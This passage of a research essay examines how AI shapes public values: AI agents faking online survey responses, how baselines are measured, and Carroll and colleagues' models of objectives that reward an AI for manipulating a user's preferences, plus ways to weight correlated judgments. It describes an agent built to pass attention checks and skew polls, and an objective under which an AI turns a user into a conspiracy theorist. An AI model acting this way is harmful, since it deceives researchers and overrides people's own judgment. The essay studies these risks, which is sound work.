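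The same cutoff probably applies to people who avoided chatbots, because language models can change how people behave even when none is involved at the time. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) call this "LLM Spillover" in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Someone may still use phrasing they picked up from an AI system weeks ago, or may act differently because they suspect others are using one. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT appeared.

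No population has ever been free of outside influence, so a baseline can only be "before" some particular exposure. Answers collected this month could still serve as a baseline for an assistant released in 2028. That baseline would include any distortion that has already happened, but comparing later answers with it would reveal further distortion.

### Language models in new surveys

To measure a change since 2022, researchers also need a trustworthy record of what people think now. Online surveys no longer guarantee one, because AI may have written some of the answers.

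Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to show how easily this could happen. Before each survey, the agent receives an invented identity, including an age, an education level and a home state. It remembers its earlier answers and types letter by letter, with plausible mistakes. In 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, it passed 99.8%. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also reported higher rents for personas with higher incomes. Westwood also showed that an operator can instruct such an agent to push a poll in a chosen direction.

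Westwood's paper shows what an agent can do, but not how many agents are doing it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is far easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks devices and behavior over time. They also want researchers to distinguish autonomous agents from people who use a language model to help write their answers. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter, and two of the five authors have ties to Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants.

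Several teams have since tried to measure how common the problem is. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran the same survey on seven platforms and with 211 people in person. They kept the five tests that best separated people from AI agents, such as checking for unnatural typing patterns and planting hidden instructions that only a machine would read. At least one of these tests was failed by 2.4% of the people they met in person. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of language models in the answers of 250 participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded preprint that applied Prolific's own detector to responses from 13 companies.

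| Source | What the researchers counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |
| Xu and Malkin | Use of a language model | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| Retraction Watch, on the Prolific preprint | Flags from Prolific's detector | 16% | Under 1% across 12 companies |

The figures differ partly because the teams counted different things, but all three found by far the most problems on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The lowest figures come from the team with a financial interest in them, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot check the detector. But the 6% that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific was not significantly higher than the failure rate among people they met in person. Fraud also predates chatbots. According to the Association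 for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman showed that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who wanted the payment.

Contamination on the worst platforms is large enough to look like a change in values. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After they removed responses that had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person average. In the running example, if 41% of the responses came from AI agents that gave the charge an average of 67, the survey average would rise from 50 to 57 even if no resident changed their mind. If only 6% came from agents, the average could rise no higher than 53, even if every agent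 answered 100.

A city's consultation may be more exposed than these platforms, because it usually has to be open to anyone with the link. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an open survey in 2025 for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them.

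Real people who get help from AI are harder to exclude. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that AI-generated answers resemble one another more than people's own answers do. A researcher comparing essays from 2020 and 2026 could therefore mistake a change in how people complete surveys for a change in how they think. Asking people not to use AI helps only partly. Xu and Malkin found that deterrents reduced its use but did not necessarily improve the data.

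Interviewing people in person or on a video call avoids most of this. It also keeps the new record comparable with the World Values Survey, since people may answer sensitive questions differently in an on-screen questionnaire than with an interviewer.

### What a move from 50 to 57 can mean

Suppose a city has done all this, interviewing the same 1,000 residents in 2022 and 2026, and their average rating of the congestion charge rose from 50 to 57. The city couldn't tell from the two averages whether the rise came from AI assistants that favor the charge, a new tram line that made driving less necessary, or reports that a similar charge had worked well elsewhere.

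A comparison group can help separate these causes. Suppose the residents in the panel all use AI assistants regularly, and the city also followed people who hardly ever use them. The second group's average rose from 50 to 52. The tram line and the news reached both groups. If they affected both groups equally, they account for two points, and exposure to AI accounts for the other five. Economists call this calculation difference in differences.

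The city would need fairly large groups. With 500 people in each, and a standard deviation of 15 points in individual changes, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.7 points. If it instead drew new samples in 2026, as the World Values Survey does for each wave, the difference would have to be about 5 points for the same chance of detection.

Spillover makes the estimate too low. Suppose that AI caused the entire seven-point rise, and that the people who hardly use it picked up two points from their neighbors and from articles that AI had helped to write. The numbers would be the same as before, but the city would wrongly attribute two of the seven points to events. As more of what people read and hear passes through AI, the comparison group's judgments shift along with everyone else's, and the method detects less of AI's influence. It would not detect an influence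 that reached everybody equally, which is the kind that does the most damage to aggregation.

Self-selection can bias the estimate in either direction if regular users' views would have changed differently even without AI. Different starting views do no harm, because the calculation compares changes. Regular users might be younger and live closer to the center, for instance, so the tram line could have moved them by five points and the others by only two. The city would then wrongly attribute the three-point difference to AI. Long-running surveys may be most valuable for assessing this risk, because they provide several earlier measurements. If the two groups had moved in parallel from 2014 to 2022, it would be more plausible that they would have continued to do so without AI.

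A lottery would deal with self-selection properly. The city could pay a random half of its volunteers to avoid AI assistants for several months, though their neighbors would still use them. Assigning whole towns at random would reduce spillover between neighbors, but the city would need many towns to cooperate, because statistical precision depends on the number of towns as well as the number of people.

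Even with a perfect estimate of five points, the city would not know whether AI had misled residents or informed them. To learn more, it could give another random group the relevant facts on paper, with no assistant. If that group's views also shifted by about five points, the assistant was probably doing little more than passing on the facts. If their views didn't shift, the city would have good reason to examine how the assistant had persuaded people.

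### Privacy, expense and missing generations

Measuring individual change requires linking each person's answers over time, so somebody must be able to tell whose answers they are. Sorting people by their exposure to AI also requires knowing how they use it, and a log of what someone asks an assistant can reveal more than their vote. These combined records would be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate the same people. Rilla and colleagues note that recording audio or video to prove that a human is answering also raises privacy concerns.

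The method also costs money at every stage. The hybrid confirmation tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervised sessions the most reliable way to verify answers, but say they require far more work from staff. In Wang's simulations, paying to observe how a team made its judgments could reduce errors and still cost more than the improvement was worth. A city could collect original ratings in every consultation, since they add only a minute to each. Repeated interviews with a panel and a comparison group make sense only for a few questions of lasting importance.

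Researchers cannot recover a baseline that nobody recorded, however much they spend. The baseline surveys of adults leave out people who were children in 2022, so by the end of 2040 they will cover nobody under 36. They also leave out many people in countries that were not surveyed. Researchers can still record what a young person thinks before a particular conversation with a particular assistant, but they cannot find out what values that person would have had after growing up without AI assistants.

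## Holding AI systems to preferences recorded earlier

A baseline can also serve as the target an AI system is scored against. Suppose a city lets an AI system run its traffic policy and scores it on how well its decisions fit the ratings residents gave in 2022, whatever they say today. Changing residents' minds would not directly raise the system's score, because the archived ratings would stay the same.

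Mistakes in the baseline also become more serious when an AI system has to satisfy it, because residents then live with the consequences of an outdated or slanted record. If the city only compares current views with that record, it may misjudge what AI has done to its residents, but it can correct the estimate later.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways to decide which of a person's past, present and future preferences an AI system should satisfy. They model one person at a time, so applying their results to a city requires further argument.

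### A model of preferences that change

AI researchers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, and a reward function scores the result. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy produces the highest expected total score over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

A single fixed reward function can't describe someone who changes her mind. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Alice would have scored that order very differently on the two occasions.

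Carroll and colleagues therefore let the person change along with the world. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions open to the AI system. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state, θ, covers everything that affects her judgments, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which is the score she would give in that state to an action a that changes the world from s to s′. Finally, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world and the person will next be in states s′ and θ′ if the system takes action a when they are in states s and θ. The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world.

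In this model, a person in one cognitive state can judge what happens to her in another. For example, you can hate the idea today of being happily deceived next year, even though you wouldn't mind at the time. The total score is therefore undefined until someone decides which version of the person scores each step. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

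### How an AI system could gain by changing Bob

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original state. His scores depend on which state he is in:

| Bob's cognitive state | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
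| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designers want Bob to be as satisfied as possible at each moment. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. If θₜ is Bob's cognitive state at step t, the system maximizes the expected value of

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where the sum runs over all the steps. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, showing them earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. From then on the gap widens. Over ten steps, the best policy makes Bob a conspiracy theorist at once and keeps him one, for a total of 800. The original Bob would have scored those ten steps at −1,000.

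Bob really is satisfied, so the system can do this without misreading him or misreporting his satisfaction. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks or viewing time over long periods come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

If the original Bob scores every step, the system can only lose by showing him conspiracy theories, so it leaves him alone. This is the appeal of a baseline as a target. Carroll and colleagues call it initial reward and write it as

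Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start.

### Why initial preferences are not a cure

Initial reward protects Bob only if the designers record his preferences before anyone has influenced him. If he was already a conspiracy theorist by then, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If some chance event later returned him to his original state and he asked the system to stop, it would ignore him and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

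This is an example of lock-in, in which earlier preferences keep governing an AI system after people have changed their minds for good reasons. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say that he wants to remain one. Lock-in can also happen without an earlier manipulator. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences at the outset. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

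Holding a system to someone's initial preferences can also lead it to change that person a great deal. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then find that he is averse to the life of a poet. Derek now scores a future as a poet highly, so under his initial preferences the assistant should push him into it and keep him there. Once he is a poet, he scores each step at −10, but those scores don't count.

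The assistant has no incentive to change Derek's preferences, but they change as a side effect of giving him what he asked for. Holding the assistant to his earlier preferences therefore doesn't stop them from changing, and Carroll and colleagues show that the result can be arbitrarily bad by his later judgment.

### Other ways to anchor an AI system

One could instead let the target move as the person would have moved without AI. This objective, natural shifts reward, weights each cognitive state by how likely the person would have been to be in it if the system had done nothing:

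Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If Charlie would have come to question his habits on his own, this objective would require the chatbot to take that into account. It also protects Bob, because he would never have become a conspiracy theorist without the system. But it fails Derek, because he would have gone on dreaming of poetry without the assistant. Every step is therefore still scored against that dream, and the assistant still pushes him. The objective also gives no credit for helping people improve in ways they would not have managed alone.

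A stricter version forbids influence altogether. Constrained real-time reward uses the same sum as real-time reward but allows only policies π that satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

The system may please the person, but it must leave every possible sequence of cognitive states exactly as likely as it would have been without the system. This rule protects both Bob and Derek, but a tutor or therapist who followed it would be useless, because every student or patient would have to end up just as they would have without help. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy the rule allows is to do nothing.

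Privileged reward puts one chosen cognitive state, θ*, in charge of scoring everything:

Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The chosen state, θ*, might be the person when she is best informed, or the idealized person of coherent extrapolated volition. Using a 2022 survey to govern an AI system in 2030 is another example, because the respondents may have changed by then. How well this works depends on the choice of θ*. If the system follows the original Bob's preferences, it protects him, but if it follows those he has as a conspiracy theorist, it feeds him conspiracy theories. Even a sensible choice can go wrong, as it does for Derek, if satisfying θ* turns the person into somebody else.

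The last proposal gives every version of the person a veto. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π when θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

The system picks a policy that passes and that can't be made better for one version of the person without being made worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call the combined rule ParetoUD. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. Unlike constrained real-time reward, this rule allows influence when every version of the person approves. However, doing nothing always passes, and it is often the only policy that does.

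The table shows the best policy under each objective if there are at least three steps and Bob starts in his original state. Its last column describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she is energized she will be glad she was and will want more nudges.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
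|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her on the couch |
| Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her on the couch |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her on the couch |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the choice of θ* | Depends on the choice of θ* | Depends on the choice of θ* |
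| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her on the couch |

Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same scores as Bob, with workouts in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to nudge her but not him, yet no general formula that uses only the scores can treat them differently, because the two cases are mathematically identical. They differ in how the change comes about and whether it is good for the person, and the scores don't include that information.

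Someone might object that nudging Diana against her wishes is paternalistic and that the cautious rules get her case right too. The formulas would then handle both cases correctly, but we would have to give up on an AI system that helps people do what they will later be glad they did.

### Replies to the dilemma

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They think influence is unavoidable once people use an AI system and not bad in itself, so they would let the system pursue a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change her.

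Two of these limits bear on anchoring. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, which are short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and values. The first limit would cap the total conflict among these layers over time. The second, "reflective endorsement", requires that the person not reject what happened, judging by the preferences she has at the end.

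Reflective endorsement alone would not protect Bob, since the conspiracy theorist he becomes is glad of what happened to him. It resembles what Carroll and colleagues call final reward, which scores every step according to the person's last cognitive state. They find that this gives a system even more freedom to manipulate than real-time reward does. The system has an incentive to manipulate Bob from the very first step, because it can turn him into someone who approves of the result. A cap on inner conflict may not help either, since Bob could be less torn as a wholehearted conspiracy theorist than he was before.

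Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and want a person's beliefs to stay grounded in evidence. In Bob's case, they would have to rely mostly on these conditions. Someone would then have to define manipulation, a problem ParetoUD was designed to avoid.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in a person's moral judgments over time, which an AI system should ideally follow, from illegitimate ones, which designers might want it to ignore. A later judgment that a person has thought through deserves more weight than one made without considering all the information. Here too, designers need to know why a judgment changed before they can decide whether the system should follow it.

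### From one person to a population

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be adapted to a group by treating the group's combined preferences as the thing that changes. They don't carry this out, and they define lock-in only for an individual, so any conclusion about a population is an inference from their model.

Real-time reward looks more dangerous for a population than for one person. Suppose an AI system serves a million people and its designers score it on their average satisfaction. Satisfying a million different tastes is hard, and it could be much easier to make everyone want one thing that is simple to supply. The objective would then reward the system for shifting everyone's preferences in the same direction. Scoring the system against preferences recorded earlier removes this direct reward.

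But a baseline can also lock in a common shift that has already happened. In the running example, the assistant raised the average rating of the congestion charge from 50 to 57. If the city records 57 as the target, the system will keep following it even if residents later see through the assistant's arguments and return to 50. As in Bob's case, the influence would still have effects after people had recovered from it.

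The cautious objectives become even harder to use. To apply natural shifts reward, the city would need to know what its residents would have thought without AI, which becomes harder to estimate as AI spreads. If unambiguous desirability blocked a policy whenever any resident would prefer inaction in any possible cognitive state, almost nothing would pass. If each of 1,000 residents independently had a 1% chance of having such a state for a given policy, the policy would have about a 0.004% chance of passing.

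Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population directly. In their model, everyone has a personal AI assistant that keeps a record, M, of its user's values, V. At each step the assistant updates the record:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

The record stays current if λ is close to 1 and consists mostly of old values if λ is close to 0. The assistant also pulls the person's values, V, toward the record, M, by α(M − V). Experience pulls them by w(E − V) toward E, the values that would serve her best in current circumstances. The full model also includes random changes and the influence of neighbors.

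A short calculation shows what an old record costs. Leave out neighbors and chance, and suppose that circumstances change at a steady pace, so that E moves by v at each step. Once the person's values and the record are moving at the same pace, the record trails her values by v/λ, and her values trail E by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Suppose E moves by 0.1 points a month and w is 0.1. Without an assistant, people's values trail their circumstances by one point. With an assistant that pulls as strongly as experience does (α = 0.1), they trail by two points if λ is 0.1 and by 11 points if λ is 0.01. If the assistant never updates its record, people's values change only half as fast as their circumstances, so the gap keeps growing.

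The model also contains what Tomašev and colleagues call "trust traps". People use an assistant more when its record matches their values, so a person and her assistant can stay in close agreement while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that AI systems should adapt as people change.

This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. One is that some set of values suits the circumstances best and that experience leads people toward it. Another is that the assistant can influence people only by pulling them toward their own past values, never toward a company's slant or a false argument. An old record can therefore slow people down in this model, but there is no manipulation for it to protect them from. The model shows how the harm from an old record grows, but not whether the protection is worth that harm. The values of α are also illustrative, and a real assistant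 might exert much less pull.

### Earlier selves and later selves

The best argument for obeying people's earlier preferences is that they sometimes ask for it. Alice told her assistant to refuse her later requests because she expected to be tempted. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and is revocable only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he changes his mind. An AI system that holds people to their earlier preferences has the same role as the wife.

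Her position is uncomfortable because he might have a good reason for changing his mind. He might have learned that the peasants would lose the land to creditors within a year, and that a school would do them more good. If she keeps her promise in that case, she does what he originally asked but defeats his purpose. To do better, she has to ask why he changed his mind.

Medical ethicists have argued over a similar question for decades. In an advance directive, a patient says how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide for herself. In one much-discussed case, a woman called Margo had asked to forgo life-sustaining treatment once dementia kept her from recognizing the people she loved. By the time she caught pneumonia, she was cheerful and no longer identified with that wish. Her doctors had to decide whether her earlier wish or her present attitude should guide her treatment.

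The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sided with the directive. He relied on precedent autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines as carrying out a decision that the patient actually made in anticipation of her current circumstances. His argument requires that Margo with dementia be the same person who signed the directive. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, he holds that personal identity survives even the most serious dementia, and he accepts that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it didn't.

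The law professor Rebecca Dresser would ignore the directive if the patient now enjoys her life. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* reports that one of her reasons is that Margo couldn't have known what life with dementia would be like, and replies that people make binding decisions all the time without knowing how things will turn out. Dresser adds in *Advance Care Planning* that directives may harm people living with dementia and discriminate against the later self. Buccafurni (2004) argues in *Advance Directives and the Problem of Personal Identity* that if identity rests on psychological continuity, the patient with dementia is a different person. A directive would then let one person decide for another.

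This debate gives only limited support to binding baselines. Even Dworkin's argument concerns patients who can no longer make their own decisions, and he recognizes a right to autonomy for adults of normal competence. Most people who talk to chatbots are competent adults. Extending his argument to them would require showing that AI influence has damaged their judgment so badly that they can't decide the question at hand, which is usually the point in dispute.

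Precedent autonomy also covers only decisions that people made in anticipation of what was coming. That includes Alice's instruction but not a survey answer from 2022, because the person who rated the congestion charge had no idea that an AI system might later enforce the rating. Dresser's point about ignorance is stronger here than in medicine, because Margo at least knew which illness she was writing about, while few respondents in 2022 could have pictured the city of 2040, with or without AI.

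The problem of identity is also worse for a population. Philosophers disagree about whether Margo is the same person, but residents who were too young for the 2022 survey certainly never committed to anything. A binding baseline would subject them to their elders' preferences. An AI system bound to what Americans told pollsters in the 1950s would still be acting for a public that mostly disapproved of marriage between Black and white people. Nobody can say which of today's common opinions will look as bad in seventy years, so a permanent baseline would probably preserve some of them.

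Defenders of baselines can answer that deferring to people's current preferences isn't neutral either. If a company's assistant has moved everyone by seven points, following current opinion means following the company. This reply is serious when there is good evidence of manipulation. Without such evidence, it would allow overruling people whenever they change their minds, even for excellent reasons. Current preferences should therefore prevail by default, and an old record should count against them only to the extent that someone can show what went wrong in between.

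### Baselines that inform without binding

A baseline can still protect people if it triggers an investigation instead of determining the decision. The city could let its AI system follow current ratings but pause any decision where the old and new averages lead to different results or the average has moved by more than five points. With 1,000 people in each survey, the sampling error of about 0.9 points would rarely cause a false alarm. Reviewers would then look at what assistants had been telling residents and what else had happened in the city.

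The city should keep comparing new ratings with the original record as well as with last year's. If opinion drifts by one point a year, comparisons with the previous year will never show a five-point change, even though opinion will have moved ten points after a decade.

Records could also expire, say after ten years, unless people renew them. This would limit lock-in and give younger residents a say, but each new record would include any distortion that had built up since the last one. For example, the conspiracy-minded Bob would willingly renew his. Keeping the expired records for comparison would at least let people see the drift.

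Another option is to let deliberation override the baseline. A panel of randomly chosen residents could hear the case for and against the charge without help from an AI system, and the city could accept the new average if the panel supported it. Hewitt and colleagues found that the effects of chatbots matched those of deliberative polls, which suggests that such panels would approve many of the changes that ordinary chatbots produce. But panel members will have used the same assistants as everyone else in the months before they meet.

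Panels would have more information if the original survey had asked people for their reasons. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, an essay from a student philosophy journal, responds to many of Dresser's concerns by proposing better ways to record and interpret directives. A panel can learn little from just a resident's rating of 30 for the congestion charge. If the resident had added that the buses were too slow to replace a car, the panel could see that a new tram line had removed the objection.

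The city could also hold an AI system to people's values while letting people change their opinions on policy. The layers that Kanwal and Tran describe suggest this, since values tend to be more stable than practical goals. A system might have to respect how much residents care about clean air compared with cheap travel, while following their current views on whether a charge is the right policy. This would let people learn from new facts, but it would not stop an assistant from misleading them about those facts. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that the wording of a question helps create the preference it is meant to record.

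Averaging old and new preferences is a less promising compromise. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves want. Equal weights on the old average of 50 and the new one of 57 give 53.5, which removes half of the shift whether it came from manipulation or from residents learning something. Carroll and colleagues note that Pettigrew leaves open how to choose the weights, and that plans can become inconsistent if people reconsider the weights at each decision.

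For a few irreversible decisions, such as giving an AI system permanent control of its budget, the city could require support in both the old record and a new vote. As with unambiguous desirability, opposition from any one source would block the decision, but the only sources would be these two sets of recorded preferences, rather than every state of mind anyone might come to have. The rule favors the status quo, which is reasonable when a mistake would be permanent. If the city applied it to ordinary decisions such as the congestion charge, residents who preferred how things were in 2022 would keep blocking change long after most of their neighbors had changed their minds.

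## Estimating independence and weighting judgments by it

A city could use today's judgments and count some of them less, instead of holding an AI system to old ones. Each resident would get an independence weight, which would be lower the more her errors seemed to overlap with other people's. Some voting and funding rules build a discount for agreement into the count, but here an analyst has to estimate who shares errors with whom. If the estimate were right, it could help a lot. In the earlier crowd, averaging only the independent half was equivalent to averaging 500 independent judgments instead of about 10.

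### The best weights when the correlations are known

Suppose several judges estimate the same quantity, and each judge's errors average zero. The covariance matrix of their errors, S, is a square table with the variance of each judge's error on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of errors everywhere else. If w is the list of weights, the error of the weighted average has variance w′Sw. The weights must add up to 1, written 1′w = 1, where the first 1 is a list of ones.

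To find the weights that give the smallest variance, we can introduce a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and set the derivative of

w′Sw − 2λ(1′w − 1)

with respect to w to zero. The result is Sw = λ1, or w = λS⁻¹1. Since the weights add up to 1, λ must equal 1/(1′S⁻¹1), and therefore

w = S⁻¹1 / (1′S⁻¹1)

The variance of the resulting average is λ. Each entry of Sw is the covariance between one judge's error and the error of the weighted average, so at the best weights these covariances are all equal. If one judge's covariance were lower than the rest, giving her more weight would reduce the variance. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this approach to Bates and Granger, who worked it out for pairs of forecasts in 1969.

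For example, three equally accurate judges each have an error variance of 1. The first two judges' errors correlate at 0.8, and the third judge's errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The entries of S⁻¹1 are then 0.56, 0.56 and 1, which add up to 2.11, so the weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. These weights reduce the error variance from 0.51 with equal weights to 0.47, which makes the three judges worth 2.11 independent judges instead of 1.96. The gain is small, even with the correlations known exactly, because there is only one independent judge to shift weight to.

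### Why estimated weights often do worse

In practice, analysts don't know S and have to estimate it from past errors. If the three judges' errors are normally distributed and the analyst has their errors on T past questions, the expected variance is the ideal 0.47 multiplied by (T − 1)/(T − 3). With 10 past questions it is 0.61, and with 20 it is 0.53, both worse than the 0.51 from simple averaging. The estimated weights do better than simple averaging only when there are at least 29 past questions.

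Simple averages of forecasts repeatedly beat more sophisticated combinations, a pattern economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews the most studied explanation, which is error in estimating the weights. Smith and Wallis showed that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are. Elliott found that even the largest possible gain from using the best weights instead of equal ones is often smaller than the estimation error.

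The weights are least stable when judges are very alike. For two judges with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives the best weight on the first as

(σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

Suppose the first judge's errors have a standard deviation of 11 and the second judge's have a standard deviation of 10. If their errors correlate at 0.85, the first judge gets a weight of 0.19. If they correlate at 0.95, the first judge gets −0.38 and the second gets 1.38. An analyst with 20 past questions could easily mistake one case for the other, because a true correlation of 0.90 would often produce estimates from 0.76 to 0.96.

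Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, found that negative weights emerge when highly correlated forecasts have similar variances. A negative weight makes statistical sense, since subtracting part of one judge's answer cancels some of the error she shares with the other. But it would be absurd in a public consultation, because a resident with a negative weight who raised her rating of a congestion charge would lower the city's result.

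The city could forbid negative weights. According to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025), this has the same effect as reducing the estimated variances and covariances of the judges who would otherwise have received negative weights, which also makes the weights less sensitive to chance. But for 1,000 residents, S contains 500,500 different variances and covariances, and an analyst with fewer than 1,000 past questions cannot invert the estimated matrix. The city would have to sort residents into a few groups, say by the assistant they use most, and assume that everyone in a group is equally correlated.

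### Estimating dependence from past answers

When the correct answers are known, past errors are the most direct evidence of dependence. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how AI models' errors correlate on tasks such as fact verification and checking mathematical solutions. When the same model answered an item several times with some randomness, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and a vote among three such answers barely reduced its losses. Combining answers from residents who each copied from the same model would help about as little.

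An answer key also shows which judges to trust when most of them are wrong together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

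Value judgments have no record of past errors. The city could instead measure residents' errors on factual questions, such as traffic forecasts, but it would have to assume that people who make the same factual mistakes also have their values distorted in the same way. I know of no evidence for that. Someone who relies on a chatbot for traffic figures may still have firm views of her own about fairness to poor drivers.

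Another approach weights people's judgments using only how often they agree. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, developed such weights for AI models and found that they consistently beat a majority vote on three datasets, one of them about maternal health. Their main analysis assumes that the models err independently once the correct answer is fixed. Under that assumption, two judges can agree more often than chance only because both tend to find the correct answer, so agreement is a sign of accuracy.

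A shared influence breaks this assumption, and the weights can then be badly wrong. If two judges answer yes-or-no questions, are right with probabilities p and q, and err independently, they agree with a probability a that satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If three judges make independent errors, their pairwise rates of agreement are enough to work out each judge's accuracy. Suppose all three are right 60% of the time, but two of them consult the same assistant and agree on 90% of questions. Each agrees with the third judge on 52%. The calculation would give an accuracy of 95% for each assistant user and 52% for the third judge. Ai and colleagues prove that, with independent errors and two options, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). By that rule, each assistant user would count more than 30 times as much as the only independent judge.

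Ai and colleagues say they extend their theory to cases without the assumption, and their methods did well on real models, whose errors are unlikely to be fully independent. But Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested polling-style methods on five benchmarks and found no consistent improvement over a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. The two papers use different baselines, a majority vote and a single answer, and a majority vote that adds nothing is easier to beat than one good answer.

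### Records of AI use

The city could instead look at what people read before they answered. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, did this on Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. They tracked how much public information each user viewed before forecasting, and found that users who viewed more put less weight on their private information. A similar log of AI use would show which residents had asked an assistant about the charge.

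A log records exposure, which is only loosely related to shared error. One resident may read an assistant's answer and reject it, while another gets the assistant's whole argument from a neighbor and never appears in the log. In the tie-breaking experiments described earlier, people who had never seen an AI system's answer still made many of the same mistakes. Using assistants with different product names doesn't establish independence either. As Wang notes, dependence is a property of judgments taken together, so estimates of it have to come from measurements or explicit assumptions.

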